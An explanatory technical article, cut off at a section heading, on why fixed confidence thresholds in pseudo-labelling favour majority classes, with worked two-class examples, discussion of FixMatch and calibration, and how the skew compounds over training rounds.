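# Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling: why a fixed confidence threshold favours majority classes and groups

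## Pseudo-labels, confidence thresholds and confirmation bias

Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning, the family of machine learning methods that learn from both labelled and unlabelled data. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of several classes) first learns from a small set of labelled examples. It then predicts labels for a much larger unlabelled set and trains again on the human labels together with its own predictions, which are called pseudo-labels. Self-training is useful when labelling is expensive. For example, a hospital may hold a hundred thousand scans but only be able to afford to have a radiologist read a few hundred.

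Some of the model's predictions are wrong, so most self-training methods keep only the confident ones. They usually apply a fixed threshold, which requires every pseudo-label to reach the same confidence, often 0.95, whatever its class. When some classes are rarer or harder than others, this filter tends to admit mostly examples of the common (majority) classes and few of the rare (minority) ones, so the next round of training uses a more imbalanced set. The model may also train on its own mistakes and become more confident in them. Researchers often call both faults "confirmation bias", although they are different.

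### The self-training loop

The idea is old. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, count Scudder's work on adaptive pattern recognition, from 1965, among its first appearances. In its early batch form the loop runs like this:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Let it predict a label, with a confidence, for every unlabelled example.
3. Move the examples with confident predictions into the training set, along with their pseudo-labels.
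4. Train a new classifier on the enlarged set and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no unlabelled examples remain, or when none of them passes the confidence test.

The selection in step 3 is necessary. Amini and colleagues note that if the first classifier labelled everything in one pass, the retrained classifier would perform the same.

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its most likely label. A neural network produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a classifier that tells dogs from wolves scores a picture 4 for dog and 1 for wolf, the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.047, so the label "dog" just passes a threshold of 0.95. Scores of 3 and 1 give a confidence of only 0.881, so the picture is left out of training.

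*Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* (Zhu, 2007) lists early uses of self-training. Yarowsky used it in 1995 to decide whether the word "plant" in a sentence meant a living thing or a factory, and Rosenberg and colleagues applied it to object detection in 2005. Zhu also warned that a classification mistake "can reinforce itself". In the plain batch loop, a pseudo-label stays in the training set once it is added, so some algorithms remove an example if the model's confidence in it later drops.

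*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) removed the separate rounds. Its network trains on labelled and unlabelled images together and recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update of its weights. Each unlabelled image receives a hard label, which puts all the probability on one class. A prediction of 0.97 dog and 0.03 wolf becomes (1, 0), whereas a soft label would keep both numbers. Training tries to reduce the average loss on the labelled images plus a coefficient α times the average loss on the unlabelled ones. In the basic version, α is zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data), then rises linearly to 3 at epoch 600 and stays there.

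Lee set no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled image received a label, and the slow rise of α limited the influence of the early, poor guesses. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 600 labels spread evenly over the ten digits, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03% and the entropy of the network's predictions on unlabelled images from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, and it is zero when one class gets all of it. Because a hard pseudo-label gives one class all the probability, training on such labels makes a network more confident.

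The threshold became part of pseudo-labelling later. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) credit Lee with the method, describe it as keeping only labels above a preset probability, and set that probability at 0.95. They chose this value by running a large search over settings and then rounding the results by hand to sensible defaults.

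### FixMatch and its loss

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) made 0.95 a standard threshold. The method combines the threshold with two altered copies of each unlabelled image. To make the weak copy, the program flips the image left to right half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%. To make the strong copy, it distorts the image heavily, for instance in colour, contrast or rotation, and blanks out a patch. The network labels the weak copy, then trains to give the strong copy the same label.

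The loss on unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge 0.95\big)\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p_m(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

Here $u_b$ is an unlabelled image, $q_b$ is the model's prediction for its weak copy, and $\hat q_b$ is the hard label made from that prediction. $p_m(y\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))$ is the model's prediction for the strong copy. $H$ is cross-entropy, which for a hard label equals minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that class. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it fails. $B$ is the number of labelled images in a batch, and $\mu$ is the number of unlabelled images for each labelled one. Sohn and colleagues used 64 and 7, so each batch holds 448 unlabelled images. The total loss is the ordinary loss on labelled images plus $\ell_u$, which has a fixed weight of 1 in most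 experiments.

Suppose the model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.97 on the weak copy of a picture, so the indicator is 1 and the hard label is "dog". If the model assigns "dog" only 0.60 on the strong copy, the picture adds −ln 0.60, or 0.51, to the sum. Another picture, whose weak copy is predicted to be "wolf" at 0.90, adds nothing because 0.90 is below the threshold, even if the picture shows a wolf.

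The sum runs over pictures regardless of class, so a class with 300 pictures above the threshold contributes 300 terms and a class with 20 contributes 20. The divisor stays at 448 however few pictures pass, so unlabelled pictures count for little early in training, when confidence is low, and for more later. Sohn and colleagues considered this a natural curriculum that removed the need for the rising weight earlier methods put on unlabelled pictures.

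FixMatch needs to take its labels from weakly altered images and train on strongly altered copies. When Sohn and colleagues took the labels from strongly altered images instead, training diverged early. When they trained on weakly altered images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With 250 labels, the full method reached an error rate of 5.07%, against 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling in the same code.

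### Why a high threshold looked safe

The argument for a high threshold starts from calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a calibrated model, nine in ten of the predictions made at 0.9 are right. If the model is calibrated, then at most one in twenty of the labels with confidence of 0.95 or more is wrong. A higher threshold gives fewer pseudo-labels and better ones. Sohn and colleagues measured the trade on CIFAR-10 with a single choice of 250 labelled images:

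| Threshold | Test error | Unlabelled images kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 100% | 6.39% |
| 0.50 | 5.87% | 100% | 5.40% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 99.82% | 5.35% |
| 0.90 | 4.90% | 99.21% | 3.85% |
| 0.95 | 4.84% | 98.13% | 3.47% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 92.14% | 2.06% |

The FixMatch paper concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than the quantity. Its results favour a threshold well above 0.5, but give little reason to choose 0.95 over other high values. Test errors at thresholds from 0.75 upwards lie within 0.3 points of each other, and in the main experiments the error at 250 labels had a standard deviation of 0.33 points across different choices of labelled images.

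The last row also shows that the model was overconfident. A calibrated model would get at most 1% of labels wrong at a threshold of 0.99, and this one got 2.06% wrong. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* that the usual way of training neural networks does not by itself produce calibrated confidence. Amini and colleagues add that a very high threshold relies too much on a confidence measure that a small labelled sample can bias.

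The best threshold also depends on the method and the data. Sohn and colleagues lowered theirs to 0.7 for ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection. The method in *Probability-density-aware Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) performed best at fixed thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7, even though nearly half of the pseudo-labels accepted at a low threshold were wrong.

Even with perfect calibration, a threshold limits only the errors among the labels that pass, and it sets no minimum on how many examples of each class are kept. The "images kept" column is a total over ten classes of equal size. At 0.95 the filter rejects 1.87% of the images, which would be nearly a fifth of one class if they all came from it.

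### Measuring what happens to a rare class

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 unlabelled pictures, 9,000 show dogs and 1,000 show wolves. A classifier labels 780 of the pictures "wolf", 600 of them correctly.

| Term | Meaning | In this pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class prior | How common a class is before one looks at the example | 0.9 for dogs, 0.1 for wolves |
| Imbalance ratio | Size of the largest class divided by size of the smallest | 9,000 / 1,000 = 9 |
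| Group | A subset that something besides the label alone defines | Wolves on grass, as opposed to wolves on snow |
| Precision | Of the examples labelled as a class, the fraction that belong to it | 600 / 780 = 77% for wolves |
| Recall | Of the examples that belong to a class, the fraction labelled as it | 600 / 1,000 = 60% for wolves |

Published experiments often use imbalance ratios far larger than 9. In *Towards the Mitigation of Confirmation Bias in Semi-supervised Learning*, Wang, Yin and Li (2024) train on versions of CIFAR-10 in which each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. One version has about 9,900 unlabelled images, with 4,000 in the largest class and 40 in the smallest, an imbalance ratio of 100. A filter could reject every image in the smallest class and still keep 99.6% of the unlabelled images.

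For this reason researchers usually train on imbalanced data but test on balanced data, which has the same number of examples of each class. A classifier that calls every picture a dog is right on 90% of the pool above, but on only 50% of a test set that is half dogs and half wolves. Accuracy on a balanced test set equals the average of the classes' recalls, so the minority class counts as much as the majority class.

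A balanced test set also makes it possible to measure recall on a class that would otherwise be rare. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, Oliver and colleagues calculated that it takes nearly 20,000 examples to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. By the same bound, CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class are enough to estimate a class's recall to within about 4 points, while ten images would give an estimate only to within about 43.

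Precision, unlike recall, depends on the proportion of each class in the data. The classifier above correctly identifies 60% of wolves and mislabels 2% of dogs as wolves. Its precision for wolves would be 97% if there were equal numbers of each animal, but in the real pool it is 77%. A good score on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence that a minority class's pseudo-labels are accurate.

### Confirmation bias and selection skew

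The term "confirmation bias" entered this literature through a paper on a different method, *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017). Tarvainen and Valpola trained a "student" network to agree with a "teacher" network whose weights were a running average of the student's own. They pointed out that a model's self-generated targets may well be wrong. If those targets weigh too heavily in the loss, the loss penalises disagreeing with them more than misclassifying a labelled example, and the model stops learning anything new. They called this confirmation bias and cited no earlier source for the name.

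Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) use the term "confirmation bias" in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* and credit it to the mean-teacher paper. They define it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted, and equate it with "noise accumulation", a name from earlier work on emotion recognition. They studied it only on data with balanced classes. Sohn and colleagues cite this paper for the term when explaining why low thresholds hurt FixMatch.

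Confirmation bias is best defined as the process in which training a model on its own predictions makes it more confident of them, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a model labels a picture of a wolf "dog" with a confidence of 0.96. If "dog" becomes the hard target, the loss is −ln 0.96, or 0.04, and the only way to reduce it is to push 0.96 closer to 1. Each training step raises the score for dog and lowers the score for wolf, in proportion to the gap of 0.04. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so a real dog at 0.96 would get the same push, which is why the method works when the predictions are mostly right.

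If a soft label and the prediction are both (0.96, 0.04), the gap between them is zero and this part of the loss doesn't change the prediction. In FixMatch, the push from a hard label is usually stronger than in the hard-label example, because the label comes from the weakly augmented copy and the model is less certain about the strongly augmented one.

Selection skew is the gap between a class's or group's share of the selected pseudo-labels and its true share of the unlabelled data. It can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 pictures pass the threshold, 4,950 dogs and 50 wolves, all correctly labelled, so precision is 100% for both classes. Wolves still make up only 1% of the selection, compared with 10% of the pool. That is a skew of minus 9 percentage points, and it raises the ratio of dogs to wolves from 9 to 99. Checking the labels for errors would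 not reveal this skew, and there would be no wrong labels for a higher threshold to remove.

Now suppose that the 5,000 selected pictures show 4,500 dogs and 500 wolves, the same proportions as in the pool, but that 300 of the wolves are labelled "dog" and 300 of the dogs are labelled "wolf". The skew is zero whether we count animals or labels. However, only 200 of the 500 pictures labelled "wolf" show wolves, a precision of 40%. Further training on these labels would make the model more confident in the 600 wrong ones. A stricter filter might help if the wrong labels have lower confidence than the right ones.

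In psychology, confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for evidence that supports their beliefs and to interpret evidence as supporting them. A classifier in self-training does not look for evidence, and both faults resemble the psychological bias only in that an early guess gets stronger without new information.

In machine learning, "confirmation bias" can refer to either fault. Arazo and colleagues use it for wrong labels, while Wang and colleagues define it as the discrepancy between the model's average predicted class probabilities over the whole dataset and the true class shares. They argue that this discrepancy can grow even when the pseudo-labels are correct, and they illustrate this with a simulation that uses no images. It repeatedly draws a small batch of labels from a two-class distribution and adjusts the distribution's probabilities to match the batch. The further the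 distribution starts from an even split, and the smaller the batches, the more likely it is to drift further away. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, which covers the case where some of the unlabelled data belong to none of the known classes, uses a separate term, "imbalanced pseudo-labels", for a lopsided set of labels.

Wang and colleagues use a measure similar to selection skew, but theirs averages over all the data, while selection skew concerns only the examples that pass the threshold. A calibrated model's average predictions match the true class shares, so its bias is zero by their measure, even though nearly all of its confident predictions can still be for the majority class.

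## Why majority examples pass a fixed threshold more often

A classifier trained mostly on dog pictures learns that dogs are common, which raises its confidence in "dog" for every picture. A wolf picture then needs stronger visual evidence than a dog picture to reach the same confidence. If the two animals look alike in many pictures, few wolf pictures contain evidence that strong, and a fixed threshold excludes most of them.

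### How the class prior enters the confidence

Networks learn the class prior early because it is an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose that 90% of the training labels are "dog". A network that assigns "dog" a probability of 0.5 for every picture has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693. If it assigns 0.9 for every picture instead, the loss falls to 0.325, which is the lowest a network can reach by giving the same output for every picture.

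Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that early in training, their convolutional networks gave nearly the same output for every image, and that output approached the average label. They also proved that this happens in simplified, linear networks whenever the network has bias terms, which are constants it adds regardless of the input.

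The prior remains in the network even after the network starts to use the images. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested this with an image of a single solid colour, which contains no evidence for any class. After training on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the network's output for this image closely matched the class shares. The match disappeared when they removed the bias terms. They also prove that the output equals the class probabilities at one point in the network's feature space. Those probabilities equal the prior only if that point carries no information about the class, so the measurement is stronger evidence than the proof.

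Bayes' rule shows how the prior affects a confidence score. For a picture $x$ and two classes,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{dog}\mid x)}{P(\text{wolf}\mid x)} \;=\; \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{dog})}{p(x\mid \text{wolf})} \;+\; \log\frac{P(\text{dog})}{P(\text{wolf})}$$

The left side is the log-odds, which determine the confidence. Log-odds of 0 give a confidence of 0.5 in each class, and log-odds of 2.94 give a confidence of 0.95 in "dog". The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio. It measures the evidence in the picture, meaning how much more likely this picture would be if it showed a dog than if it showed a wolf. The last term is the log of the prior ratio and is the same for every picture. With nine dogs to each wolf, it is log 9, or 2.20 (all logarithms here are natural). With more than two classes, the raw score for each class contains the log of that class's prior, as *Prior2Posterior*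 (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) shows in a derivation.

The prior in this formula comes from the training data, even if the data the model later labels has a different mix of classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, trained a small network on equal numbers of two classes, then tested it on data in which one class made up only 10%. Its accuracy was 90.1%. They then multiplied each class's output probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one and rescaled the results to sum to one. This raised accuracy to 94.0% with the same network and test data.

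The learned prior can also be more skewed than the class counts. Bhat and colleagues estimated it by averaging a network's predicted probabilities over its training set, a version of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) with an imbalance ratio of 200. The network gave the largest classes more probability than their share of the data and the other classes less.

Odds show how a fixed threshold disadvantages a rare class. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If there are nine dogs for each wolf, the prior odds are already 9 to 1 for "dog", so the evidence in a picture needs to favour "dog" by only 19/9, or about 2.1 to 1, to reach the threshold. For "wolf", the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the evidence must favour "wolf" by 19 × 9, or 171 to 1. That is 81 times the ratio needed for "dog", and 81 is the square of the imbalance ratio.

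When one of two classes is more than 19 times as common as the other, the prior alone gives it a confidence above 0.95, so even a blank image passes the threshold as a majority example. This is rarer with many classes. In the version of CIFAR-10 with 4,000 of about 9,900 unlabelled images in the largest class, the prior gives that class a confidence of only about 0.40.

### The two-class example

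A small calculation illustrates how large the effect can be, though not how often it occurs in real networks. Each unlabelled example is a single number $x$. The 9,000 majority points are drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean +1, and the 1,000 minority points from one with mean −1. Both distributions have a variance of 1. The classifier is computed from the exact distributions and prior, so it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

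The log-likelihood ratio of two normal curves with variance 1 and means +1 and −1 is

$$-\frac{(x-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(x+1)^2}{2}=2x$$

so the log-odds in favour of the majority class are $2x+\log 9$.

A point at the centre of the majority class, $x=+1$, has log-odds of 4.20, which is a confidence of 0.985. A point at the centre of the minority class, $x=-1$, has log-odds of $-2 + 2.20 = 0.20$, so the classifier gives even the most typical minority point the majority label, with a confidence of 0.55.

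Without a threshold, the classifier gives each point the more likely label. That label is "minority" when $x$ is below −1.10, which is true of 461 minority points and 161 majority points. The classifier therefore labels 622 points, or 6.2% of the pool, as minority, although the true share is 10%.

At a threshold of 0.95, the log-odds must be at least 2.94 for a majority label and at most −2.94 for a minority label. The first condition holds when $x$ is at least 0.37 and the second when $x$ is at most −2.57. The expected counts are:

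| | Selected with majority label | Selected with minority label | Not selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 majority points | 6,610 | 2 | 2,388 |
| 1,000 minority points | 85 | 58 | 857 |
| All points | 6,695 | 60 | 3,245 |

About 73% of majority points pass the threshold with the right label, but only 6% of minority points do. Minority labels make up 10% of the pool but only 0.9% of the selection, a skew of minus 9.1 percentage points, and the ratio of majority to minority labels rises from 9 to about 112. More minority points pass with the wrong label (85) than with the right one (58).

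The prior causes all of the difference between the two classes. If each class had 5,000 points and nothing else changed, 32% of each class would pass the threshold with the right label.

Tian, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, give a general formula for the labels that a fixed threshold selects from two normal classes, which provides a check on these counts. With the values of this example it becomes

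$$P(\text{majority label})=0.9\,\Phi(0.626)+0.1\,\Phi(-1.374)=0.6695$$
$$P(\text{minority label})=0.1\,\Phi(-1.571)+0.9\,\Phi(-3.571)=0.0060$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Multiplied by 10,000, these probabilities give 6,695 and 60.

A stricter threshold makes the selection more lopsided:

| Threshold | Majority labels | Minority labels | Minority share of labels |
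| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9,378 | 622 | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 8,557 | 238 | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 6,695 | 60 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 3,804 | 8 | 0.2% |

*Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) reports cases in which pseudo-labels from real networks were skewed further towards majority classes than the true labels of the same images.

### Why calibration does not remove the skew

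The classifier in this example is perfectly calibrated for each class, because its confidence is the true probability of the label. Among the selected labels, 98.7% of the majority labels and about 97% of the minority labels are right. Overall, only about one in eighty selected labels is wrong.

Because the model is calibrated, its average prediction matches the true class shares, so the minority class receives 10% of the total probability. However, most of that probability comes from points where the model is unsure. The threshold rejects 3,245 points, of which 857 (26%) belong to the minority class. Turning probabilities into hard labels and discarding the uncertain ones therefore removes most of the minority class from the training set. Better calibration alone would not solve this problem.

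Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, reports a related result in statistics. A calibrated classifier estimates the probability that each person belongs to a group, and a researcher uses those probabilities to measure the group's effect on an outcome. Replacing the probabilities with thresholded labels biases the measured effect, typically towards zero, while using them directly avoids this bias. Kurbucz studies a single regression and makes no claim about the accuracy of a classifier trained on such labels.

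### Why the classes must overlap

An uneven prior produces a large skew only if the classes overlap. Suppose the means are +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, with everything else the same. The log-odds are then $6x+\log 9$. The prior still adds 2.20, but the evidence at the centre of each class is now 18 instead of 2, so the prior rarely matters.

| Class means | Majority points selected with the right label | Minority points selected with the right label |
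| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 and −1 | 73.4% | 5.8% |
| +2 and −2 | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| +3 and −3 | 99.8% | 98.4% |

In the last row, minority labels make up 9.9% of the selection, almost exactly their true share. A fixed threshold reduces the share of a rare class very little if the class is easy to recognise, even at an imbalance ratio of 9. To predict how large the skew will be, we therefore need to know how strong the evidence in a typical minority example is, as well as the imbalance ratio.

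How much the classes overlap depends on the model as well as the data. A network that has seen few labelled images may not have learned the features that separate dogs from wolves, so the two classes can overlap in its scores even if a person could easily tell them apart.

### Causes that the example leaves out

Unlike the Bayes-optimal classifier, a real network has to learn the right answer, and it learns common classes sooner. Each training example contributes a term to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, so if nine in ten examples are dogs, most of the terms come from dogs. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022), the first training steps reduce the loss on the majority class but increase it on the minority class, because the gain on the many examples outweighs the harm to the few. The network learns the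 minority class only once the majority's gradient has become small enough. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports networks whose accuracy on minority training examples fell to 0% in the early epochs and later recovered. The effect was minimal in datasets with low imbalance.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, measured the order of learning on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, large classes from small ones by step 150, and the two small classes apart by step 183. When they gave examples from the small classes more weight in the loss, the network improved on all the classes together by about step 70.

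They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which learning to tell small classes apart takes longer than for large classes, by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio. For a ratio of 10 the factor is 3.2, somewhat below the 4.6 in the experiment. In their model, the ordinary and weighted losses lead to the same final solution, so the delay would disappear with enough training. The effect of the prior would remain, since it is present even in a perfect classifier. The delay still matters in methods such as FixMatch, which assign pseudo-labels from the start of training, and repeated training can carry an early skew forward.

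Classes also differ in difficulty. Nassar, Herath and colleagues (2021), in *All Labels Are Not Created Equal*, tracked FixMatch's pseudo-labels over the first ten epochs for the four classes that looked most like other classes and the four that looked least like them. A smaller fraction of the images in the look-alike classes passed the threshold, and more of the labels that passed were wrong. We should expect this when two classes split the probability between them. If a network gives a picture 0.55 for "bicycle" and 0.42 for "motorbike", the two classes have a combined probability of 0.97, but neither label passes the threshold.

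A fixed threshold can favour one class even when classes are equally common, if they differ in difficulty. In *FreeMatch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) analysed two normally distributed classes of equal size and a classifier whose confidence depends only on the distance from the midpoint between their means. They found that a fixed threshold selects unequal numbers of labels if one class is more spread out than the other, and that it rejects more points as the means move closer together.

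A higher threshold does not always make the labels more imbalanced, although they state that it does. Suppose the two classes have means of +1 and −1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the log-odds are $2x$. The more spread-out class then gets 43% of the labels without a threshold, 49% at 0.95 and 64% at 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.95 nearly balances the labels, and raising it to 0.99 reverses the original imbalance.

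Rarity can itself make a class harder to recognise. With only a few examples of wolves, a network may learn too narrow a range of appearances and give an unusual wolf a low probability of being a wolf. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes this problem in networks that are fully retrained on imbalanced data. Test images from rare classes remain widely scattered in the network's features, so the network underestimates their likelihood and therefore the probability that they belong to those classes. Correcting the prior in Bayes' rule would not remove this error, because the error is in the likelihood. If the classifier in the two-class example underestimated the minority likelihood by half everywhere, the share of minority points selected with the right label would fall from 5.8% to 2.8%.

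Neural networks also tend to be overconfident. Kurbucz notes that newer architectures are better calibrated than older ones, though still imperfectly. It is tempting to blame overconfidence for the skew, but the two-class example suggests that this depends on its form. Suppose that the classifier doubles all its log-odds, so that it is equally overconfident in both directions. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.81:

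| | Calibrated | Log-odds doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority points selected with the right label | 73% | 91% |
| Minority points selected with the right label | 6% | 20% |
| Minority share of selected labels | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Wrong labels among those selected | 1.3% | 3.2% |

When overconfidence is even across classes, the selection can become less skewed but contain more errors. Overconfidence makes the skew worse if it mainly favours the common classes, as it did in the network whose learned prior Bhat and colleagues measured.

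### Skewed pseudo-labels on balanced data

The class prior is not the only cause of imbalanced pseudo-labels, because they also appear when the data are balanced. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class and a balanced unlabelled set. When they averaged the predicted probabilities over all the unlabelled images, some classes received far more than a tenth of the total. The imbalance was largest early in training and persisted as training continued.

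This differs from the skew in the two-class example. A calibrated network would give each class a tenth of the total probability on balanced data, so this network was miscalibrated. It behaved as if some classes were more common than they were, which Wang and colleagues call "false majorities". Their measurement covers all unlabelled images, including those below the threshold, so it shows a bias in the predictions but does not isolate how much the threshold adds.

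"Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels" attributes much of the imbalance to confusion between similar classes. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes. When such confusion runs mostly in one direction, one class gains labels and the other loses them. The paper's proposed correction, DebiasPL, adjusts the network's scores according to its average predictions.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can classify images without labelled examples of the classes. They applied it to about 1.3 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. The ten classes it predicted least often were usually close to other classes in CLIP's image features, while the ten it predicted most often were more distinct.

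Applying a confidence threshold made CLIP's labels more imbalanced, as in the two-class example. At 0.95, more than 60 of the 1,000 classes received no labels. A lower threshold distributed the labels more evenly, but more of them were wrong. Despite the greater imbalance at high thresholds, a new network trained on CLIP's labels with the researchers' correction was most accurate at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 (67.7%, against 55.9% at 0.2).

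The evidence that similarity causes the imbalance is suggestive, but it comes from comparing classes as they are, without varying their similarity and measuring the effect. The choice of labelled images may also matter, since four images can represent one class well and another badly. In one comparison, FixMatch's accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across different sets of 40 labelled images (four per class), but only 0.7 points with 250. This fits the idea that chance has more influence when labels are very scarce, although it does not show which classes gain.

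Balanced data sometimes produce balanced pseudo-labels. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* found balanced pseudo-labels for unlabelled images from known classes. The pseudo-labels for images from unknown classes were imbalanced and became more so during training, until the network put all of these images into a single class. The paper suggests that labelled data can correct the network's mistakes on known classes but not on unknown ones.

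## How the skew grows from one training round to the next

A classifier learns how common each class is from its training set, and in self-training its own predictions supply many of the labels in that set. This creates a feedback loop. If the threshold admits too few minority examples, the next model trains on data in which the minority class is rarer than it really is. That model assigns minority examples lower confidence, so fewer of them pass the threshold in the following round. Methods such as FixMatch recompute pseudo-labels at every weight update, so the loop runs continuously.

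### The two-class example over several rounds

In the first round, a threshold of 0.95 selects 6,695 majority labels and 60 minority labels. Suppose the next model learns its prior from these labels alone and then labels the same pool again. Its prior ratio of majority to minority is 112 instead of 9, which raises the constant in the log-odds from 2.20 to 4.72. A point now receives a confident minority label only if its $x$ is −3.83 or less, whereas the cutoff was −2.57 before. Only about 2 of the 10,000 points meet the new cutoff.

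Meanwhile, the $x$ required for a confident majority label falls from 0.37 to −0.89, and 455 of the 1,000 minority points now lie above the limit, up from 85. In the third round the model selects no minority labels and gives 953 minority points the majority label. The fraction of selected labels that are wrong rises from 1.3% to 5.0% and then to 9.6%. The skewed selection leads to wrong labels because each model applies a prior that is further from the truth than the previous model's.

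Most methods keep the human labels in the training set. Suppose that 1,000 true labels, 900 majority and 100 minority, always stay, and that the model replaces its pseudo-labels in each round. The minority class's share of the training set then changes as follows:

| Training set | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected pseudo-labels only | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 0% |
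| Selected pseudo-labels and 1,000 true labels | 10% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| The same, weighted as in FixMatch's loss | 10% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The second row levels off near 1% because the 100 true minority labels stay in the training set throughout. By then the set contains about 10,000 majority labels and 103 minority labels, only 3 of which are pseudo-labels. Almost all the examples added from the unlabelled data are labelled as majority. Without a threshold, the original classifier recognises 46% of minority points, and the classifier at this stage recognises 10%.

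True labels have more influence in the third row because FixMatch weights its labelled and unlabelled losses equally. The 1,000 true labels together count as much as the 10,000 unlabelled points would if they all passed the threshold. The minority share still falls, but it stops at 5.9%.

These calculations re-estimate only the prior and keep the likelihoods, the two bell curves, fixed. A real network would also relearn the likelihoods from a biased sample. The 58 minority points that the first round labels correctly have an average $x$ of about −3.0, whereas the true centre of the class is −1. A model that learned from them would estimate a minority distribution that is too narrow and centred too low. This example cannot show whether that would speed up the decline or slow it down.

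### When the skew stops growing

The skew grows from round to round only if the classes overlap, which is also the condition for skew in a single round. If the class means are +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the minority share of the selected labels falls to 8.1% in the first round and then stays at 7.9%, even when no true labels remain in the training set. With means of +3 and −3, it stays at 9.9%. A shift in the prior moves the cut-offs slightly, but if few minority points lie near them, the next selection is almost the same as the last.

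It also matters whether new data replace the old. Researchers have studied this question in work on "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on data generated by earlier models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) analyses a sequence of linear models. The squared test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each model's output replaces the previous training data, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate.

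Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Position* (2025), an essay on what "model collapse" means, contrasts the claim that errors stay bounded if real data keep some minimum share of the training set and certain other conditions hold with the claim that synthetic data do serious harm unless their share shrinks to almost nothing. Both claims have a counterpart in the two-class example, where 1,000 true labels keep the minority share above zero but leave it at a tenth of its true value. This is only an analogy, because self-training generates labels for real examples, not the examples themselves.

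A disparity can also grow unnoticed while the average stays stable. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on their own synthetic text developed wider demographic disparities well before they showed the usual signs of collapse. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, improved while the disparities widened.

Repeated rounds sometimes help the weaker classes. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) applied self-training to tweets in three classes. Between an early round and a later one, the smallest class grew from 10% to 17% of the selected pseudo-labels, while the largest fell from 58% to 45%. However, this model gave rare classes more weight in the loss, and the selection rules limited imbalance, so the result does not show how a fixed threshold behaves on its own. *Enhancing CLIP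 with CLIP* (2023) found a "Robin Hood effect", in which repeated pseudo-labelling raised the accuracy of the classes that CLIP initially recognised worst and maintained or lowered the accuracy of those it recognised best.

### Errors that reinforce themselves on balanced data

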